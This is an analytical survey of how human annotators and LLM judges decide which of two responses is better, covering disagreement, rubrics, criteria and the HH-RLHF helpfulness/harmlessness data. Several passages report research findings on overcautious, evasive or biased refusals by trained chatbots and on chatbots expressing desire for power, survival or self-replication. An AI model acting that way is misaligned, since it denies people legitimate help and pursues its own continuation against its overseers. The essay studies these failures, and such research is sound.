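| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
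| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

An ambiguous request can divide annotators even if they have the same priorities. One user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduced itself as robust and scalable, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators could choose differently because they had different ideas of what the user wanted.

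Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. That is probably right for questions of taste, such as which of two poems is better. It is less certain for length and formatting, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so the researchers may have often attributed a disagreement to length when one annotator had in fact spotted an error that the others missed. When three of the researchers labeled the same samples, they agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The finding that style often divides people is more reliable than any single percentage given for a cause.

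Annotators may also disagree because both responses are good enough and the task makes them choose. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia accepted or rejected each of three responses to a prompt separately, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

Chua and colleagues found that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-approved responses, which they attribute to different cultural and historical perspectives. Asked when Malaysia became independent, for instance, someone might reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% figure therefore shows that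 people often find several answers acceptable, but it provides little evidence of why.

### Reward models on divided pairs

A reward model should give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and tested whether a small gap in scores identified the pairs annotators strongly disagreed about. The models' AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing, which gives 0.5. Training on every annotator's label instead of only the majority's didn't help.

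On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average helpfulness scores rated the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they were divided and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. The gap was somewhat smaller for divided pairs than for pairs annotators agreed on, but still well above the gap for ties.

An LLM judge often named a winner even when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs they disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

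Zhang and colleagues identified pairs that divide annotators more accurately with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. Their best versions reached an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is still too low to identify these pairs reliably. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work by training reward models to predict both the average score and how much scores vary.

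### When the same person judges again

Disagreement between two people is hard to interpret without knowing how often one person disagrees with herself. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small test in which participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored personal information about them and one that didn't. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions didn't suggest that a more personal one was better.

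Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called the response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes were probably from a preference to a tie. Still, two people with identical criteria who were each as inconsistent as these participants would agree only about 68% of the time. Annotators can therefore agree only around 70% of the time without any lasting difference in what they value.

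Some participants may have switched criteria between sessions, for instance from wanting a thorough answer to wanting a quick one. But slight preferences were less consistent, which suggests that some of the changes in preference involved responses that participants found nearly equal on both days.

Annotators may be more consistent when they are told which aspect of the responses to compare. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. These differences are too small to be conclusive, and the annotators were judging similarity, not preference.

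A group's overall preferences can stay stable even if those of individual annotators change. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their annotators' criteria might drift during the project, so they kept including comparisons between one model's summaries and summaries written by people. The proportion of annotators who preferred each kind stayed roughly constant.

Annotators can be consistent without sharing a standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer the same way every time they were asked, and their labels would still measure different things. Inconsistent annotators can also affect the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent ones, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, although removing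 any other group of annotators would also change some close majorities.

### Do annotators share a standard?

When nobody tells annotators which criterion to use for "better", the task might imply one for everyone, each annotator might use her own, or there might be no criterion that settles the choice.

The task clearly helps annotators judge which response is better. In one of Cao and colleagues' control pairs, the responses answer a question about layering clothes. One gives three tips, and the other suggests wearing a short-sleeved top under a long-sleeved one with a jacket. All 21 models and all seven people chose the tips. But a pair like this requires hardly any weighing of one quality against another. On the pairs that had divided the models, where each response usually had some advantage, the same seven people agreed on only 57.6% of verdicts. Annotators seem to learn from the task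 which qualities count in a response's favor much more reliably than how much each one counts.

The evidence that each judge has its own standard is strong for language models but weaker for people. The weight each model gives to different qualities stays much the same from one half of the data to the other. Movva and colleagues found that some annotators consistently prefer paragraphs to lists, but in PRISM the weight a person gave to length in one half of their conversations barely predicted the weight they gave it in the other half. Both studies had few labels per person, so people's priorities may be more stable than these results suggest.

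Some labels probably reflect no settled standard, especially when annotators have only a slight preference, though a changed answer alone doesn't prove it.

Annotators could judge pairs with real trade-offs twice, some weeks apart, each time choosing the better response overall and comparing the two on each attribute. If an annotator's overall choice changed but her attribute comparisons didn't, the likely cause would be carelessness or shifting priorities. If her attribute comparisons changed too, she had probably noticed something new. Neither human study collected both repeat judgments and attribute comparisons. The seven raters in *JudgeProfile* judged each pair once, and the ten people in the other study who returned after three days gave only an overall preference.

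## Experiments that change the response, the answer format or the criterion

Past choices alone can't show that an attribute such as length caused a verdict. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing and seeing whether the verdict changes. They have changed the response's tone, the way annotators record a judgment, and the criterion annotators are asked to apply.

### Confident wording and factual errors

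*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first measured how much different errors affect scores when annotators are given no definition of quality. Four language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5, using "whatever criteria you think are important". Another group marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevant material or refusing a reasonable request.

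When the researchers used the marked errors to predict the scores, refusals lowered a score the most. Factual mistakes and misstating something in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest.

The crowdworkers may still have cared about accuracy, since an error can lower their score for a response only if they notice it. A follow-up experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and had crowdworkers mark errors in the new responses. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves.

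| Hidden instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to the researchers | According to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the responses that contained the most errors, even though the workers had an explicit criterion and instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

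The hidden instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% when the models had no instruction. The researchers' own checks allow for the difference in real errors, but the checkers had also designed the study. Excluding the refusals made little difference to the conclusions.

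Another group rated how assertive each response was. These ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores, which could mean that assertiveness makes a response seem better or that good responses seem more assertive. The responses written under the authoritative instruction got slightly higher quality scores than those written with no instruction, which is some evidence that tone itself has an effect.

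Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers responses that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make its statements false. A bad overall impression seems to affect how people judge individual attributes, so a developer can't assume that annotators asked about accuracy will judge accuracy alone.

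### Scoring after a search for errors

The crowdworkers who checked each response for a list of errors also gave it an overall score. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than did scores from people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that the list changed what people paid attention to when they judged overall quality.

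That is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. An annotator who spots an error will mark it and probably lower the score too, while annotators in the other group may never have noticed it. The correlation would therefore be higher among annotators who searched for errors, even if the list hadn't changed anyone's standard. Comparing both groups' scores with a third group's error marks would be a fairer test.

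The average scores weakly suggest that the list mattered. Falcon 40B scored 3.79 without the list and 3.66 with it, while MPT 30B scored 3.76 without it and 3.77 with it. Falcon's responses misrepresented the prompt more often than MPT's (8.1% against 3.1%) and went off topic more often (6.9% against 2.2%), and both faults were on the list. But these differences in score are tiny, and the other models' scores also changed a little.

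### Rating each response or choosing between two

Annotators can score responses one at a time or choose between two. If they apply the same standard both ways, they should usually choose the response with the higher score.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons give the same results, using 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs. Both groups were told to consider qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and coherence, along with their own subjective judgment. The ratings and the comparisons gave different results 59% of the time.

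That figure counts ties. In 45% of cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of cases, or about a third of the cases in which both produced a winner. Agreement was still poor, because the formats gave the same result 41% of the time and unrelated judgments with the same share of ties would have matched about 33% of the time.

The study can't show that the format caused the difference, because different people used each one. It also doesn't establish which criterion each format encourages. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare responses. Yet in an example the paper discusses at length, the people comparing chose a response because it was dense, and the people rating marked it down for that.

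In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people both rate responses and choose between them directly. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. An annotator's ratings and direct choices gave the same result 60% of the time and opposite winners 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, only one format produced a winner.

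Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. In their data, changing the annotator seems to matter at least as much as changing the format. Two annotators who compared the same pair directly gave the same result 59% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50 between an annotator's own answers in the two formats and 0.40 between different annotators in the direct comparisons.

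Some of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency, which Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't measure because nobody used the same format twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated an identical comparison preferred the same response 68% of the time. The two studies used different materials, but changing the format doesn't seem to add much inconsistency beyond this.

Even when annotators are given a named criterion, the answer format can affect how often they agree. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), annotators judged how well responses to a concern about vaccines were tailored to the reader's opinions. They agreed on 57.3% of labels when they compared two responses directly, but on only 44.2% when the researchers worked out preferences from separate scores for each response, partly because the scores produced more ties (19.5% against 8.5%).

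Detailed rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, can produce even more ties. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people who scored outputs of known quality on individual criteria gave the better and worse outputs the same score about three-quarters of the time. People who compared outputs directly picked the better one more often than chance, but about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, because the better outputs may have needed to be longer.

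The answer format can also affect how much a model seems to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its direct comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with another model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons could easily overestimate the progress.

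### One pair under two criteria

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) changed the criterion while keeping the responses the same. In context-aware preference modeling, the judge first settles the context, such as the user's purpose or the quality that matters most, and then decides which response is better in that context.

Suppose a student writing about how ibuprofen works would find response A 2 points better, while someone treating their own back pain would find response B 3 points better. Pitis and colleagues argue that an ideal annotator who doesn't know the context would average over the possibilities:

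$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z)\,\Delta_z$$

Here $\Delta_z$ is A's advantage in context $z$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of that context. If 20% of the people who ask are students, A's average advantage is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.0, so B is better. An annotator who assumes that 70% are students gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5 and chooses A. She picks the wrong response because she overestimates the share of students, even though she judges A's advantage correctly in both contexts.

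Pitis and colleagues show that a reward model's error can't exceed the sum of two parts, where a hat marks the model's estimate:

$$|\Delta-\hat{\Delta}| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z-\hat{\Delta}_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat{\Delta}_z|\,|p(z)-\hat{p}(z)|$$

The sum on the left comes from misjudging the responses when the context is known, and the sum on the right from misjudging how likely each context is. The annotator above makes only the second kind of error, which comes to 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, the gap between +0.5 and −2.0. Telling her who was asking would reduce this error, but collecting more labels from people who share her assumption wouldn't.

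To test whether models can use a stated context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which of two responses is preferred. In one, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response that covers nutrition and history is better if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, while the one that covers sales and supply chains is better if the criterion is the economic impact on the food industry. Another version of the data replaces the criterion with a situation, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

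The table shows how often different judges chose the intended response.

| Judge | No context | Stated criterion | Described situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| UltraRM, a conventional reward model | 52% | 88% | 77% |
| Pitis and colleagues' reward model, trained on similar examples | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| People (100 samples) | Not tested | 97% | 95% |

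Without a context, no judge can do better than about 50%, because each response is the right answer half the time. People were nearly as accurate when given a situation as when given an explicit criterion, but GPT-4 Turbo was 15 points less accurate with a situation. It was much better at applying a criterion than at working out which one a situation called for.

The examples show that changing the criterion can reverse a preference, but not how often this happens with ordinary prompts, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote every pair to be reversible. In Preference Bench, an existing dataset in which one response is usually better regardless of the criterion, adding the criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy only from 85.4% to 86.0%.

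Pitis and colleagues also tried to supply the missing context for real votes on Arena. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, their own reward model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response had won, accuracy rose to 90.9%. That improvement is partly circular, because the context can reveal the winner. But the small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the winner suggests that it is hard to work out what a voter wanted from the prompt and responses alone.

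### Supplying what the user left out

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary prompts that leave out something important, such as whether the person asking "Is coffee good for you?" has high blood pressure. They found 1,881 such prompts in five test sets and used language models to write follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". People judged about 76% of the follow-up questions in a sample to be important.

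The fairest test keeps the responses the same and changes only whether the judge sees these answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model won in each case, and the rest were ties.

| Models compared | LLM judges, no context | LLM judges, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
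| Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

The context changed which model the LLM judges preferred in every row, although Claude's original lead was only 0.3 points. It never changed which model people preferred when the responses stayed the same. People reversed two of the results when the models also saw the context and wrote new responses, but the texts being compared were then different.

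The human results are quite uncertain because there were only 100 prompts for each pair of models, and different people judged with and without the context. Individual verdicts could also have changed in both directions and canceled out. But the context probably had some effect, since Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9 and ties increased from 4% to 18%.

Context also raised agreement among people by about 3 to 5 points, but with the responses held fixed, none of these increases was statistically significant. The increases are also hard to interpret because of how agreement was measured. If two out of three people choose the same response, that counts as 67% agreement, so three people flipping coins would average 75%. Without context, people scored between 66% and 71%. Ties can lower the score, but these scores are still close to what guessing would produce.

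People who saw the context had to check whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before they gave a preference, so some of the effect may have come from the checklist, as in the priming result of Hosking and colleagues. Evaluators' explanations shifted 5 to 7 points away from surface qualities such as style and length. This suggests that some people rely on style because they don't know what else the user needs.

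### Changing only the word "better"

A literature search found no experiment in which human annotators judged the same pairs of responses under two wordings that differed only in replacing "better" with a term such as "more helpful" or "more accurate". This is a serious gap because such an experiment would be the most direct test of what "better" means to annotators.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) has a similar design. One hundred annotators saw pairs of answers to a question and chose which looked more like it was written by a real user of the platform, and which they would prefer to like or endorse. But each annotator made both choices on the same page, so one choice could influence the other, and neither question was about which answer was better.

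The people who checked the examples from Pitis and colleagues could apply a stated criterion, since they chose the intended response at least 95% of the time. But nobody asked them to pick the better response without a stated criterion, so their answers can't show which one they would have used by default.

The missing experiment would need a control group that answers the "better" question twice, because people change their answers even when the question stays the same. If asking which response is "more helpful" changed no more labels than repeating the "better" question, annotators were probably already judging helpfulness or something very close to it. If asking which is "more accurate" changed many more labels than the repeat, a developer would know not to treat the original labels as judgments of accuracy.

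### One broad principle or several specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment with a language model as the annotator in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They used questions meant to get a chatbot to express a desire for power, survival, self-replication, risk or an identity of its own. An Anthropic language model compared two answers to each question according to a written principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels.

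The principles for one reward model addressed these five traits directly, while those for another concerned only what was good for humanity, for instance which response someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. The questions and answers were identical, so any difference between the two reward models came from the principles.

The reward model trained on specific principles was slightly better at recognizing the traits. The one trained on broad principles nearly matched it on some traits but did poorly on insistence on self-identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity. The model trained on broad principles did better on general tests of harmlessness, which neither set of principles addressed directly.

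A broad principle may cover problems that nobody thought to list, but it leaves the labeling model to decide what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves important value judgments to an opaque system. "Good for humanity" is more specific than "better" but doesn't determine how much a small risk should count against a useful answer.

Kundu and colleagues then used a reward model based on the broad principles to train chatbots. The one trained without any data on helpfulness eventually became evasive. Whether it was the safest of the three chatbots compared depended on whether evasiveness counted as a fault. It scored as the most harmless on an automatic measure of harmful content. But crowdworkers, who were told to penalize evasiveness when both answers were harmless, rated it lower on harmlessness late in training.

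### Reward models that read the criterion

Some recent reward models can take a criterion as input along with the prompt and responses, so a developer can change what these models reward without collecting new labels.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind on 150 written principles and tested it on 50 new ones, such as favoring clear language without jargon. Four language models supplied the correct rankings, and people checked them. The model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, about the same as GPT-4.1 at 82.5%. Three conventional reward models scored between 63% and 71%.

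A version trained and tested without the principles still got 67.4% right. If the correct choices had depended only on the principles, it should have scored close to 50%, like the judges without context in the pizza example. It scored higher probably because ten models had tried to follow each principle, and the stronger ones wrote responses that were better in most respects. Including the principle improved accuracy by about 14 points, but a model can get much of the test right by judging general quality.

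Yu and colleagues also tested their model on pairs much like the two ibuprofen answers, in which one response is correct and concise and the other is detailed and well formatted but wrong. Given a principle that put accuracy above length and presentation, the model chose the correct response 84.4% of the time, compared with 35% to 56% for six conventional reward models. The principle can't account for all of this advantage, since the language model they started from already scored 74.4%.

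Many recent systems use a rubric with several criteria instead of one principle. The reward can then be a weighted sum of the response's scores on each criterion, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes. Suppose a rubric gives two points for the correct daily limit of ibuprofen, one for advice about food and one for explaining how the drug works. Despite its dangerous limit, Response A would get two points for its advice and explanation, the same total as a response that gave only the correct limit.

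*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with adding up points. It instead adapts a statistical method from exams that accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. A model estimates both properties for each criterion, then estimates the response's overall quality from which criteria it passes and fails. On hard criteria in medicine and science, this improved results by 2.8 to 5.6 points. But the method assumes that all the criteria are signs of one underlying quality, which is doubtful when criteria such as completeness and brevity conflict.

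Another solution is to give some criteria strict priority. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks responses by hard rules and uses broader principles only to break ties. About 41% of pairs in its tests were tied on the rules. On those pairs, the principles agreed with the test's own labels 58–59% of the time, not much better than guessing. Written criteria seem to be much less useful once both responses have met the basic requirements.

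*PReMISE* (2026) treats the rubric as part of the measuring instrument. It keeps the LLM judge the same and edits the rubric until the judge gives high scores to responses that people would accept. (Cao and colleagues instead left the judges' attribute verdicts alone and adjusted the weights.)

### Whether LLM judges follow the criterion

A written criterion is useful only if the judge applies it. Pitis and colleagues tested this by telling judges "We are seeking bad examples" and asking them to rate poor responses higher. On Preference Bench, GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with 85% of the labels, so it would have agreed with 15% if it had reversed every verdict. With the new instruction, it agreed with 31%. The much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 87%, so the instruction seems to have had little effect on it.

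Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether a response met a criterion, then whether the same response met the opposite criterion. Its verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. When the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed correctly in 37.7% of cases.

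Even a perfect judge might not reverse every verdict when the criterion is reversed. If the criterion is "gives the correct dose" and its opposite is "gives an incorrect dose", a response that mentions no dose fails both. Still, these rates are very low. Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity isn't the problem, but they tested only one small judge. Results from Pitis and colleagues suggest that larger models follow unusual criteria better.

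Irrelevant details of a rubric can matter too. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept the descriptions of each level, so that the best description might go with 1 instead of 5. It then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals, allowing for the judge's normal variation between runs. The reversed scale did not match the original better than a simple repeat did in any of the 35 combinations of judge and test. Agreement dropped most for GPT-4o mini on three of the tests. A developer who relies on a written rubric can run the same check, and should also reverse a few criteria to see whether the judge's verdicts reverse too.

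## Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately

A developer can build the criterion into the data by asking annotators a separate question about each value, instead of giving a judge the criterion along with the responses. Anthropic did this in 2022 with helpfulness and harmlessness, in the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), reports that developers have used it to train more than 200 models.

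### Two tasks and two questions

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models for two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with something like editing a document. At each turn they read two responses and chose "the more helpful and honest (i.e. better) response". In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, so the other counted as the harmless one. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness.

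In the first question, "better" means more helpful and honest. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what helpfulness and harmfulness meant, because the researchers wanted to test a training method, not define an ideal assistant. They also chose workers mainly for the quality of their conversations, without checking their labels. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the workers' on a sample, the two agreed only about 63% of the time.

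The detailed instructions made the two tasks overlap. They told workers judging helpfulness that the AI should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so a refusal could be the more helpful response. They also suggested that red-teamers ask for important information and treat factual errors as harmful. A worker who noticed the dangerous ibuprofen limit in Response A could therefore judge that response worse in either task.

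Many workers probably wouldn't have noticed false claims. Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. One of the paper's test cases pairs an honest "I don't know" about US presidential elections with a polished explanation that gets the number of electors wrong. The reward model scored the explanation much higher. The dataset uses one label for both helpfulness and honesty, and when the two conflict, workers probably favor the one that is easier to see.

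### Worse than chance

Bai and colleagues tested how the two kinds of label interact by training reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data couldn't explain differences between the models.

A reward model trained on only one kind of label did far worse than chance on the other, so it could tell the replies apart but tended to prefer the wrong one. If a user asks how to rob a bank, the most helpful reply is a plan, so a model that has learned only to reward helpfulness will score the plan above a refusal. A model that has learned only to reward refusals could score a refusal above a recipe when a user asks how to bake a cake.

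Training on both kinds of label largely solved the problem, especially for larger models, which did better on both tests and were less sensitive to the proportion of each. Bai and colleagues also tried keeping the data the same and giving errors on harmlessness up to ten times as much weight in training. The heaviest weighting lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that reward models may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models are better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

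Training reward models on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels made them slightly underconfident. Those trained only on helpfulness labels predicted very accurately how often workers would choose one response over another.

### Different questions or different prompts?

The experiment shows that labels from the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks aren't interchangeable. But the change in covering value may not have caused the score to reverse, because the prompts changed too. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpfulness conversations covered subjects like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness conversations included digital piracy and alcohol, and many contained slurs or words related to crime.

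Suppose every worker preferred the more helpful response unless it would cause harm. They would choose the fuller answer about cakes and the refusal about robbery. A reward model trained only on comparisons like the cake one would learn that fuller answers are better, so it would also score the fuller answer about robbery higher. It would do worse than chance on the second set of labels, even though the workers applied the same standard to both sets.

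The success of mixed training fits this explanation. A single score can't match opposite labels on the same pair of responses, but it can favor full answers to some prompts and refusals to others. Different kinds of data can also be combined without conflict. When Bai and colleagues mixed their comparisons with OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, large reward models lost no accuracy on either set.

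The experiment therefore shows that the question and the prompts together changed the learned score, but not how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers need annotators to answer both questions about the same pair of responses.

### What counted as harmless

Workers interpreted "harmful" in very different ways. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten groups, including racist language, theft, privacy, drugs, violence, pranks and irrelevant prompts that couldn't provoke anything harmful. One worker asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes. Each comparison carries the same weight in training, and the data contain no record of how serious the harm was.

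The auditors also read 4,200 of the responses labeled as more harmless and put each into one of three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for reasons of safety or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5% were unhelpful, because the model misunderstood, repeated the question or wrote nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

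The auditors judged the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a reward model trained on these labels had few good examples of how to turn down a harmful request and many examples of failure.

To see what models learn from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older language models on it. GPT-2 Large almost never refused after training on the helpfulness half alone. After training on both halves, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Terms for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appeared more often in the harmlessness half, and the model may have learned to associate certain groups with harm. When they removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity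 terms, GPT-2 Large refused only 23% of safe prompts. A second model also refused fewer safe prompts, but the third refused slightly more.

These results probably overstate the problem for larger models, since Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at learning from both kinds of data. The auditors also detected refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", which would count some confused replies as refusals.

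### Rewarding evasive answers

Anthropic had already run into a related problem with some of its early chatbots, which gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy, for example, to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the data. Red-teamers always picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would be. A chatbot can easily learn to say "I can't answer that," and few replies would be judged more harmless.

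The workers were right to treat evasive answers as harmless, because such answers usually are. But the developers wanted a model that engages with a bad request and explains what is wrong with it.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to correct this by replacing the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's. For each comparison, the model chose between two responses according to a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers trained one reward model on about 183,000 of these labels and about 135,000 human labels for helpfulness. The resulting chatbot was almost never evasive.

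They also changed the question for the people who tested the finished models. Earlier testers had simply chosen the more harmless response. The researchers asked the new testers to choose the more thoughtful response over the more evasive one if both were similarly harmless. A chatbot trained only on helpfulness and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were now much closer in harmlessness than in the earlier work. The researchers think the new wording was the reason, which is plausible, but they had also retrained the models and hired testers from a different company.

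Under the new instruction, judgments of harmlessness again depend partly on helpfulness, since explaining an objection is more useful than changing the subject. The written principles also had side effects. Some overtrained models responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurances to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts, so the researchers rewrote principles to discourage overreaction.

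### Both questions about the same pair

For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Peking University had annotators check each response against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if none applied. The annotators then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A safe response always had to rank above an unsafe one on harmlessness, while helpfulness depended only on the clarity, relevance and quality of the information. Accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would therefore rank high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness.

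Under these definitions, annotators can label one response to a prompt as more helpful and the other as more harmless. How often this happens depends heavily on the prompts. The BeaverTails prompts came from red-teaming, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict unusually often.

In early consultations for *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that crowdworkers could have trouble with the artificial separation of helpfulness and harmlessness, and wrote a guide to explain the difference. Under this separation, an annotator who calls a drug recipe helpful is using the word in a technical sense. Anthropic's workers, whose instructions favored politely refusing a highly inappropriate request, might have called the refusal more helpful. A developer who pooled the two sets of helpfulness labels would be combining judgments about different covering values that share a name.

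Dai and colleagues also had crowdworkers give a single overall preference between responses from the first round of the project. Workers agreed 61.7% of the time on this question, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels but less than 80% of the overall preferences. This is some of the best evidence that people agree more when the question specifies which quality to compare.

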